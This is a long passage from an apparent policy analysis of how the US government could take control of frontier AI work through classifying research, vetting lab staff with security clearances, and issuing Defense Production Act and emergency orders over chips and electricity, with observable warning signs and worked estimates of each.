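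Other signs appear in the research literature. A paper may disappear from a public archive, a developer may publish less, or a well-known researcher may stop publishing while still employed, as many nuclear physicists did in the early 1940s. All of these also happen for reasons unrelated to the state, such as when authors withdraw papers because they find errors or researchers move into management.

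### Commercial secrecy

Competition is the most common innocent explanation for a decline in published research. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI chose to leave out the model's size, its training compute and how the company had built its dataset, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed its own six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

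A broader measure has moved in the same direction. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, compute and use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two scores are not exactly comparable because the 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies. The index measures disclosure about models and does not count research papers. Nothing in it indicates that classification caused the drop, and commercial pressure is enough to explain it.

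A general decline in publishing is weak evidence of classification, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the government has classified a developer's research. If it has, there is a 90% chance that the developer will publish less. If it has not, there is a 60% chance that competition will produce the same decline. After seeing the decline, the observer should raise the estimate only to about 7%.

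Now suppose that university researchers, who have no product to protect, also stop publishing on one narrow subject at the same time. The observer thinks this has a 50% chance of happening under classification and a 2% chance otherwise, so the estimated probability of classification rises from 5% to about 57%. These numbers are illustrative. The second pattern deserves more attention because a company's trade secrecy does not stop a university from discovering and publishing the same method.

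The subject matter of withheld research also helps distinguish commercial secrecy from state secrecy. Companies have most reason to hide what makes their products better or cheaper, while states have reason to hide methods of attacking networks or designing weapons, including ones that nobody could sell. This test is imperfect because developers also voluntarily withhold dangerous findings.

### What secrecy leaves visible

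Successful classification hides the evidence that outsiders would use to detect it. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a single-author preprint, that a classified national security AI track is separating permanently from commercial AI and developing abilities that the public cannot see or measure. Outsiders would find little direct evidence of such a track if this were true, but they would also find little if the track were small or did not exist, so a lack of evidence cannot settle the question.

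Grogan also argues that governments gain independence from developers by holding open weights. A government could train an open-weight model further on secret data and classify the result, since the government produced it. Publication rates might not fall, because no developer would have to withdraw a paper. The original developer would also keep control of its own models, so a secret state programme could grow without any transfer from a company.

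Large classified programmes still need money, and some of that spending is public. The US government publishes a yearly total for its national intelligence programme, so an unusual increase would be visible even if its purpose were not. Other public evidence is just as unspecific. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported in November that the Defense Department wanted to manage its growing volume of classified material more easily, but outsiders can't tell from this whether AI accounts for the growth.

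Classified work needs secure rooms, and a large training run needs a data centre. Construction permits, grid connections and satellite images can reveal such a site before it opens. Job advertisements can appear even earlier. A developer that begins recruiting machine-learning researchers who already hold security clearances probably expects secret work, and the location and specialities in the advertisement may suggest what kind.

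Officials who cannot set an earlier date for declassifying information normally set it at 10 years, and they can extend that to 25. Formal disclosure after that long would come too late for anyone to respond to a transfer of control.

Lawsuits can come to light sooner, and their names and dates are public even when a judge hears the secret evidence in private. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), an inventor claimed that a secrecy order had made him lose financing and licences. According to Sierra IP Law, the court accepted this as a valid kind of claim but awarded nothing after trial because the evidence of loss was too speculative. Anthropic went to court in March 2026 over its designation as a supply chain risk, which put its dispute with the Department of War on the public record. Lawsuits reveal only the cases in which someone resists, because a developer that willingly accepts secrecy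 has no reason to sue.

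## Security clearances and vetting for laboratory staff

Once a government makes research secret, it has to decide who may read it, which the United States does through security clearances. A personnel clearance is the government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level, and a facility clearance is the equivalent decision about a company. Vetting is a broader term for background checks, most of which employers carry out. If a government could decide which researchers work on a developer's main models, it would control who sees the research and the weights, even if it had classified neither.

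### How a company and its staff obtain clearances

A company needs a sponsor to apply for a facility clearance. The sponsor, either a federal agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance, must show that specific work, usually a contract, requires classified access. In most cases the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of War, then handles the rest of the process.

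The company signs a security agreement and declares its foreign ties. The declaration covers foreign holdings of 5% or more in any class of shares, foreign directors, debts, income from abroad and agreements with foreign parties. If a foreign interest could influence the company in ways that endanger classified work, the company must reduce that risk before it can be cleared. For a small investor, a board resolution barring it from classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner with effective control may have to hand its voting rights to government-approved American citizens.

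Frontier developers raise money abroad, so this review matters to them. ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office* reports that Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. xAI was worth well over $100 billion, so that stake falls below the 5% line, but the form also covers agreements like Humain's plan to build a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI.

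The most senior manager, the chair of the board and the officials responsible for security and insider threats need clearances at the same level as the facility. Other directors don't need clearances if the board formally excludes them from classified information. The whole process commonly takes several months, or longer if foreign ownership is a problem.

The company can then nominate staff, but only those who need access for their work. The rules forbid it from building a pool of cleared employees for possible later use. Each nominee completes a long questionnaire about jobs, relatives, finances and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview people who know the nominee. A government adjudicator then decides, using guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and debt.

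Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, though officials occasionally give a non-citizen with rare skills limited access. A rejected applicant can appeal within the government. Courts have rarely reviewed the merits of a denial since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

In late 2024 and the first half of 2025, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) took about eight months on average to complete the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases. Secret cases took roughly half as long. A 2004 law had set a target of 60 days. DCSA was reducing its backlog during 2025, so times may have fallen since. It can also grant an interim clearance, often within weeks, if early checks find nothing worrying.

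### Five signs, from weak to strong

| Sign | Who decides who works on the main models | Where an outsider might see it |
|---|---|---|
| A small cleared team serves government customers | The employer | Job advertisements, contract notices |
| Executives or directors hold clearances | The employer | Company statements, career profiles |
| Officials help to vet ordinary researchers | The employer, with government advice | Official programmes, staff accounts |
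| A binding rule limits access by nationality | The government decides whom to exclude | Lawsuits, departures, sudden reassignments |
| Staff need a clearance to work on the main models | The government, person by person | Ordinary research jobs that require citizenship |

Control passes to the government when a nationality limit becomes binding. The company still chooses among eligible people, but it can no longer give an excluded researcher access. A clearance requirement goes further because it lets officials refuse any individual, including a citizen whom the company badly needs.

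#### Cleared teams and executives

OpenAI already has staff with security clearances. Its job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist* is for someone to manage clearances, briefings and visits for staff who support classified work. The job involves a "high-volume operational queue", and OpenAI describes a suitable candidate as having Top Secret eligibility and current access to especially restricted intelligence material. The advertisement doesn't give the number of cleared staff, and the queue includes routine paperwork as well as new clearances.

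Security clearances among a developer's staff are weak evidence that control is passing to the government. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon have employed cleared staff for years while also selling to other customers. A chief executive's clearance adds little evidence, because a company can't hold a facility clearance without one. It would be more informative if a developer's heads of research, whom the rules don't automatically cover, all obtained clearances at about the same time, because officials might be sharing intelligence with them or planning joint work.

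#### Government help with vetting

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Agencies must adopt advanced commercial models quickly, buy from several suppliers, and ensure that no company can switch off or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on without approval.

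The memorandum gave the Department of War, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may" include "assisting with personnel vetting", as well as sharing threat intelligence and joint testing. Agencies could therefore meet the deadline without helping to vet anyone, and companies could decline to take part.

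Another clause orders work on a reserve of AI experts outside government who could help with national security problems. If its members needed clearances, researchers across the industry might soon hold them, but the government would have no say over their ordinary jobs. An observer who counted only cleared researchers could wrongly conclude that control of AI had passed to the government.

Companies have a practical reason to accept federal help with vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California law that requires employers who commission an investigative report on a candidate to disclose what the inquiry covers, obtain written consent and provide a copy on request. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a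 counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Federal agencies could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation.

That solution could also weaken the employer's control. A company that receives a negative recommendation without the reasons can still hire the person. But if the new employee later stole something, managers would have to explain why they had ignored the warning, so most would probably follow the recommendation.

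In RAND's study of security regimes, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They set out four options for AI:

- a regulator, created by Congress, that could inspect high-risk developers and suspend their operations;
- security approval as a condition of selling to the federal government;
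- certification by an industry body;
- self-regulation with voluntary government help.

Wider access to government vetting is part of the last option, which RAND's study rates as the least secure and the least burdensome for companies. The vetting line in the June memorandum is therefore close to the mildest policy RAND considered.

Strict regulation does not always put officials in charge of each hire. At American nuclear power plants, the federal regulator sets the rules for background checks, but the plant's operator decides whether to admit a worker. At ports, which are also under ordinary regulation, the government has the final say over individuals because a federal agency issues the identity card that workers need to enter secure areas unescorted.

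The government may also lack the staff to vet laboratories quickly. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had only two people to oversee 27,000 academic research awards and responded by ordering automated screening. Those awards go to universities, but a large vetting programme for AI companies would need many of the same skills.

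Demand from specialists for vetting adapted to sensitive AI work looks moderate. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere, lists it as a priority, but the experts did not rank it among the ten most important.

#### Limits by nationality

According to Just Security, The Information reported that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but that industry resistance kept the idea out of the June executive order. The order contains no such rule, which is consistent with the report but does not show how seriously officials took the proposal. Ten days after the order, a Commerce Department letter briefly imposed the same restriction on Anthropic's foreign staff.

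Milder controls have existed for decades. Companies that handle export-controlled technology use technology control plans, which set out who may see what. Just Security recommends that AI developers adopt similar plans and vet each employee according to the damage they could do. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with official watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on biological weapons would face a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy model weights would face something close to a clearance investigation.

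Employers make most vetting decisions, but the government makes some. If a foreign employee's work involves controlled technology, the company may need an export licence for that person, who must stay off the work until officials decide. The rules on military technology set a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. If unreleased models often produced controlled information, these rules could limit which nationalities may work on them, without any new announcement.

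#### The cost of excluding foreign researchers

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A smaller share would lose access under a ban on foreign nationals, since the estimate includes naturalised citizens. Export rules treat permanent residents like citizens but clearance rules do not, so a clearance requirement would exclude more people than a limit based on export law.

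Even a narrower ban could deprive American laboratories of many skilled researchers. Just Security also cites MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, which found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China recruits foreign researchers through programmes such as Qiming, so some of the people American laboratories excluded could strengthen its industry. Something similar happened with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked on American military research. US officials withdrew his clearance in 1950, and he left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

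Insiders are still a real danger. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. But screening people by origin produces many errors. Under the first Trump administration's China Initiative, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges, according to Military Times. Excluding people for their foreign ties may stop some thefts, but most of the people excluded will have done nothing wrong.

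#### Clearance as a condition of employment

Tighter internal security at an AI developer is often not a sign that staff need government clearances. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, cites a July 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had limited the number of employees who could see sensitive projects, but OpenAI itself chose who had access.

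US immigration law generally forbids employers to hire only citizens unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. If a developer's job advertisements began to demand citizenship for ordinary research posts, the developer would probably be following a government requirement. Companies can misread the rules, though. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum by wrongly claiming that export law required it. The department dropped the case in 2025.

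### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September. OpenAI found it two days later, identified him as the suspect and dismissed him. The company told the news agency AFP that it had no evidence that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

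Early claims suggested a link between Alfozan, the arrested OpenAI engineer, and a foreign government. Prosecutors described frequent messages between him and a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*. He also had a one-way ticket there. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as a reason to win the "super intelligence race".

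Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, and in November they told the court they knew of no evidence of espionage or work for a foreign government. They also said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. On 24 November the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. His lawyer objects to the attention paid to his nationality and argues that a person's birthplace is not evidence of anything (The National, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026).

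Alfozan's case is a poor argument for a nationality limit based on export law. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, relaying Fortune, reports that he had held a green card (permanent residence) since 2020, so the export rules would have treated him like a citizen. A clearance requirement would have excluded him, and an investigation might have found his foreign contacts. But he worked on the product team, so a system that matched checks to a person's access to model weights would probably not have examined him closely.

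The government's response has so far focused on crime. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department unit, announced on 5 November, to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Clayton also chairs a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* lists its committees, which cover incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but not staff vetting. These measures do not support reading the arrest as a sign that officials will soon choose laboratory staff.

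### Travel restrictions on Chinese researchers

Chinese officials have reportedly focused on restricting researchers' travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States without an urgent reason. Those who went reportedly had to declare their plans and brief officials afterwards. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent held their passports. A year later, the Financial Times reported that officials had stopped two founders of Manus, an AI start-up, from leaving China while regulators reviewed its sale to Meta.

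These reports rely largely on anonymous accounts, and they describe different degrees of control. Travel advice leaves a researcher some choice, at least formally. A company that holds passports may be acting for the state or guarding its own secrets. An exit ban is a government decision. These measures give officials power over whether a researcher's knowledge leaves the country, but they don't determine who may work on a model inside China.

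### How long clearing several hundred researchers would take

Suppose the US government wants 400 researchers at one developer to hold Top Secret clearances, and the company already has a facility clearance. If 60% are citizens, 240 can apply. The company submits 40 applications a month for six months. Nine in ten applications take eight months, and the rest take 16.

Under these assumptions, half of the 240 would have clearances after about 11 months, nine in ten after 14 months, and all of them after 22 months. A company without a facility clearance would need several more months. Researchers with many relatives or colleagues abroad might also take longer than average to clear.

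In an emergency, officials could process clearances faster. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) had a caseload of more than 200,000 in 2025, so 240 urgent cases would not overwhelm it. If all 240 people applied in the first month and a typical case took three months, nine in ten would have clearances after four months.

An outsider who noticed the effort after two months would therefore have about a year's warning at the normal pace and two months' at the faster one. The applications would be strong evidence of classified work, because a company is not allowed to request clearances for staff who have no such work to do. Several hundred requests from a main research team would mean that classified work there had begun or was about to begin.

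This lead time exists only if officials wait for the clearances before they restrict access. They could also impose the requirement immediately and let citizens keep working under interim approval. Control would then pass to the government on the first day, and the months of investigations would reveal the change only after it had happened. A ban on foreign staff gives even less warning because it requires no investigations. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the June letter.

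The effect on the 160 researchers without citizenship would be the hardest part of any such plan to conceal. Many would have to change projects or leave, and their new jobs would appear on public career profiles within weeks.

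## Emergency orders over computing power

A government can also limit what a developer builds by deciding who gets chips and electricity. The United States has no law specifically for allocating AI compute, so officials would have to rely on general powers over industry and the electric grid, most of which Congress created between the 1930s and the 1950s.

### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act has three active parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the government prioritise orders and allocate supplies, and it is the only part that lets officials displace a company's other customers. Title III lets the government expand production with loans, subsidies and purchase commitments. Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers.

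The president has delegated most Title I powers to federal departments. The Department of Commerce applies them to most industrial goods through a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, according to a training presentation by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce office in charge of the system.

The basic tool is the rated order, a purchase order with a priority rating. It must contain the rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement certifying that the order is for national defence, according to the Department of Commerce's *Step-by-Step Guide* (2025). If any of these is missing, it is an ordinary order, and a supplier that gives it priority has no legal protection against other customers' claims over late deliveries.

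There are two ratings, DO and DX. DO orders go ahead of all unrated orders. DX orders, which are for programmes of the highest national priority, go ahead of both unrated and DO orders. A short code for the programme follows the rating. In "DX-A2", an example in the Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), A2 is the code for missiles.

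A company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) allows urgent emergency-preparedness orders to set a deadline as short as six hours.

The grounds for refusal are narrow. A company that can't meet the delivery date must reject that date but offer the earliest one it can meet, and it can't cite a clash with ordinary customers as the reason. It may refuse a buyer who won't accept its normal terms of sale or payment. It may also refuse an order for something it doesn't normally supply, according to *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025) by the American chip manufacturer SkyWater Technology. Wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

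A company can refuse a rated order for something it does not supply. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon would struggle to use this exception because they rent out computing time, but a developer that sells only access to its finished models could argue that it doesn't supply raw computing time. Officials would therefore probably send the order to the cloud provider, and the developer might first hear of it when the provider withdrew some of the chips the developer rents. A provider that had followed the regulation would be protected against the developer's claims.

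A company that accepts a rated order must place rated orders with its own American suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order. But the system has no force outside the United States, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Rated orders could change which American customer receives those chips, but they could not compel the Taiwanese factories to make more.

### Allocation

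A rated order moves one buyer to the front of the queue. Allocation lets officials divide up the supply itself. The Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) introduced the current standards for allocating materials, services and facilities. Officials can issue three kinds of allocation order:

- A *set-aside* requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A cloud provider might have to keep a fifth of its chips free.
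- A *directive* requires a company to take or stop a particular action, such as leasing chips to a certain class of customer.
- An *allotment* caps how much of a resource may go to a particular use, such as training commercial models.

An allotment on commercial training would come close to deciding what developers train. It is also the nearest existing equivalent to the central body for allocating compute that Cheng and Katzke include among their levers.

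Under the act, the president can control how a material is generally distributed in the civilian market only after making two findings. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and the government must be unable to meet defence needs otherwise without seriously disrupting the market. AI chips might well pass this test during a shortage. One precedent is the Federal Emergency Management Agency's use of allocation in April 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country.

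### Expiry and renewal

Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the powers three times for short periods. The latest extension moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The president signed it on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

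During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies cannot award new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* adds that they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. Four of the Act's provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Cloud providers could therefore agree to pool chips for a national project even while the government could not compel them.

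A short lapse or a routine renewal of the act is weak evidence about control of AI, because both have happened for decades. A change in the act's terms would be more informative. A House bill to extend the act to 2031 passed in committee 41–0 in April 2026 but had no Senate companion by mid-August. It would limit Title I priorities to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would also cap control over a material's general civilian distribution at one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

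Limiting these powers to declared emergencies could give outsiders an earlier warning, because the president must publish such declarations. The limit would be easy to meet, though, because a president might argue that an existing emergency already covers AI. Several national emergencies have been in force for years, including one declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

### How the size of an order changes its effect

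Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips in the United States. It uses 80,000 to train a new model and 20,000 to answer customers' requests. The training run needs 4.8 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. On 80,000 chips, it takes 60 days.

The government then places a rated order for some of the chips, with no end date. The company can put every remaining chip into training and suspend its products, or it can keep 20,000 chips for customers and train on the rest.

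| Chips the order takes | Chips left | Training time if all of them train | Training time if 20,000 serve customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 48 days | 60 days |
| 30,000 | 70,000 | about 69 days | 96 days |
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 120 days | 240 days |

The company can absorb an order for 30,000 chips by finishing training about nine days late if it shuts off its products, or 36 days late if it keeps them running. The government has the final say over those chips, but the company still decides what to train and roughly when to finish. This is close to ordinary procurement, with the government acting like a very large customer served ahead of others.

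An order for 60,000 chips doubles the training time even if the company stops serving its customers. If it keeps serving them, the run takes 240 days, long enough for a rival that still has all its chips to complete four runs of the same size. By choosing the size of the order, officials would in effect decide whether the company could remain a frontier developer, even if they had no interest in its model.

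A practical way to tell procurement from control is to ask whether the company could absorb the order by rearranging its own business, since no exact number of chips separates the two. An order for 30,000 chips would be a minor purchase from a cloud provider with a million chips but could ruin a start-up with 35,000.

The delay also depends on how long the order lasts. If the government took 60,000 chips for only 30 days, and the company kept serving its customers, the run would take about 83 days. An open-ended order for half as many chips would delay it more. All these figures assume that the company can change the number of chips a run uses without losing time. Real runs need chips with fast connections to one another, so an order that split up a cluster could cause a longer delay than the table shows.

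The example also shows roughly what it would take to stop every large training run outside a government project, a possibility Hastings-Woodhouse raises. Officials would need to issue orders of the larger kind to every major cloud provider and developer at about the same time. That would probably require allocation, and so many customers would lose capacity that the orders would be very hard to hide.

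### Seizure and the steel case

A rated order obliges a company to sell, but it does not let the government take over a data centre and run it. The 1950 act originally included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953.

The Supreme Court had set the main limit on seizure the year before, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a planned national steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. Truman argued that a strike would endanger the troops and that his constitutional powers as president and commander-in-chief allowed the seizure.

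On 2 June the Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Black's majority opinion held that the president needed authority from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that he had neither. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion. He thought presidential power was strongest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's will. A rated order for computing time under Title I falls into the first category. Seizing a data centre without statutory authority would fall into one of the other two, and a court might treat the 1953 expiry of the requisition power as evidence that Congress did not want presidents to have it.

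One of the two statutes at issue in 1952, the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. One section lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses. Lawyers would dispute whether a data centre's computing time fits that description. An attempt to use this section against a cloud provider or developer would be much stronger evidence of a transfer of control than a rated order.

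The steel case also shows how long legal protection can take. The Court ruled 55 days after the seizure, which was quick for a case of that importance. In the example, a company without its chips for that long would have lost almost a full training run before it won.

### Emergency electricity orders

Data centres need electricity as well as chips. During a war or an electricity emergency, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935 lets the energy secretary order power plants to generate electricity and grid companies to connect, deliver or transmit it. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

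The second Trump administration has used this power often. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay open, and then kept renewing the order. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department authorised the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites.

The Michigan order directed a power company, and the Texas one used data centres as sources of electricity. Neither decided which AI company could run its chips. Officials could try to use section 202(c) to send scarce power to one data centre and leave others short, since the section covers delivery as well as generation. That would be a new use of the law, and the published order would reveal it almost at once. A series of orders to keep old power plants open is usually not a sign that the government is taking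 control of AI, even when officials cite growing demand from data centres.

### What the US government has done so far

#### The 2023 reporting rule

The US government first used the Defense Production Act on frontier AI to collect information. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the act to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

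The order did not let officials stop a training run or claim a chip, so it transferred none of the six decisions. It did begin to give the government a list of where the country's largest clusters were, which officials would need to allocate compute sensibly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposal became final.

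The order's repeal after 15 months suggests that it was not a first step towards state control of compute, though an observer in 2023 could reasonably have read it that way. The episode also shows that a president can invoke the act for AI, and later stop using it, without asking Congress.

#### Rated orders and the act's other uses

The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 overview lists several recent uses of the act, including for pandemic supplies, munitions, clean energy, minerals and natural gas. It does not mention an order covering AI chips, but one could still exist, because rated orders are ordinary purchasing documents that agencies rarely announce. The Department of War places about 300,000 of them a year, by a commonly cited estimate.

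In February 2026, the department threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic over the terms on which it could use the company's models, not over the company's chips.

Headlines about the act are often misleading because much of the publicity goes to Title III. In October 2026, for example, Trump determined that oil production and refining were essential to national defence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, this allowed him to offer financial incentives for oil projects, pipelines and fuel storage. A similar announcement about chip factories or data centres would give companies money, perhaps with conditions, but would not give officials control of their computing power.

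#### Computers that the government owns

A government that wants compute can also buy its own. President Trump launched the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The mission is meant to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of the department's national laboratories into one AI platform for research. One planned machine, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, as many as the company in the example has in total.

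The Department of War asked for $29.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year to build secure data centres and buy AI supercomputers under its AI Arsenal initiative (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). An official described the result as "government-owned AI infrastructure". MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, a figure that may cover more projects.

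Much of this money was still uncertain in late 2026. The $46 billion is part of a $350 billion request that the administration wanted to pass through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress had not approved it by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the prospects for defence funding.

Government ownership of computers does not by itself take any decision away from a developer. It may make emergency orders less likely, since officials who have enough chips have less reason to claim someone else's. The risk to developers comes from how the government buys chips, because military contracts routinely carry DO ratings and AI Arsenal purchases might carry them without any separate decision about AI. If chips were scarce, tens of thousands could then go to the military ahead of commercial buyers.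 Outsiders might see only a large purchase and longer waits for everyone else.

### Restrictions that leave compute in private hands

Governments often restrict access to compute without directing where it goes. US controls on chip exports to China are one example. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, on a trade blacklist that bars American firms from selling it chips. US officials have the final say over whether such foreign buyers get the chips, so the government controls part of the decision about where compute goes. But the rules do not require Nvidia to sell the same chips to anyone else, and they take nothing from American developers, who may find chips easier to get.

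The 2026 pause on grid approvals for data centres in Texas may force new data centres to wait or build their own power plants, and developers counting on them may have to delay training runs. The pause does not give officials any say over what existing data centres do. A 2025 Texas law goes slightly further by requiring large new electricity users to cut their consumption when the grid operator orders it during a severe shortage. That could interrupt a training run for hours, but the operator would be acting to prevent blackouts, regardless of which model was training.

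Both kinds of restriction can still favour one company over another. If officials exempted only developers that accepted government terms, they could use a rule meant to protect the grid to influence what those developers build. The exemptions would be better evidence of government control than the rule itself.

### What outsiders could see

| Sign | When it would become visible | Other likely explanations |
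|---|---|---|
| A public tender for AI computing with a priority rating | Often weeks or months before delivery | Routine military purchasing |
| A presidential finding that AI chips are scarce and critical | Probably within days, if published | Few |
| Cloud customers lose capacity or receive chips late | Days to months after the order | Shortages, factory faults, a larger commercial buyer |
| A supplier reports the effect in a financial filing | Up to four months or more after the order | Ordinary changes in demand |

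The first sign is the easiest to look for, because US procurement rules require the government to state in a tender whether the contract will be a rated order and which rating it will carry. A DO rating on a military computer purchase would be unremarkable, but a DX rating on a large purchase of AI chips would mean that senior officials had given AI compute the same priority as the country's most urgent weapons programmes. Classified purchases would not appear in public tenders.

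A supplier's public guidance is much weaker evidence. SkyWater's summary shows that the chip manufacturer expects to handle rated orders, but not how many it receives or what they are for.

How quickly an emergency order takes effect depends on which chips the government wants. The blogger jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer, estimates in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that redirecting chip orders would take months or years. Putting existing capacity to a new use could take only weeks if the new user knew how to run it. Delayed deliveries would therefore give more warning than a claim on chips that are already running.

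Financial filings would usually come too late. Large American companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file their quarterly report, so a supplier that received an order on the first day of a quarter might not mention it for more than four months. By then, a developer would have lost enough time for two 60-day training runs. Companies must report some important events within four business days, but it is unclear whether a rated order would count. A cloud provider with a million chips might not consider an order for 30,000 important enough to report.

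## Military and intelligence command of deployed models

A government can decide what a model is used for without controlling the developer's chips, by buying the model on terms that let its own officials choose the uses. Announcements of such purchases rarely show how much control the supplier keeps over those uses, so outsiders have to look at where the model runs and what the contract allows.

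A military has only bought access to a model if the developer can still refuse requests, change the model or end the service. It commands the model if its own officers can use it as they choose, for as long as they need it, without the developer's consent.

### The test of command

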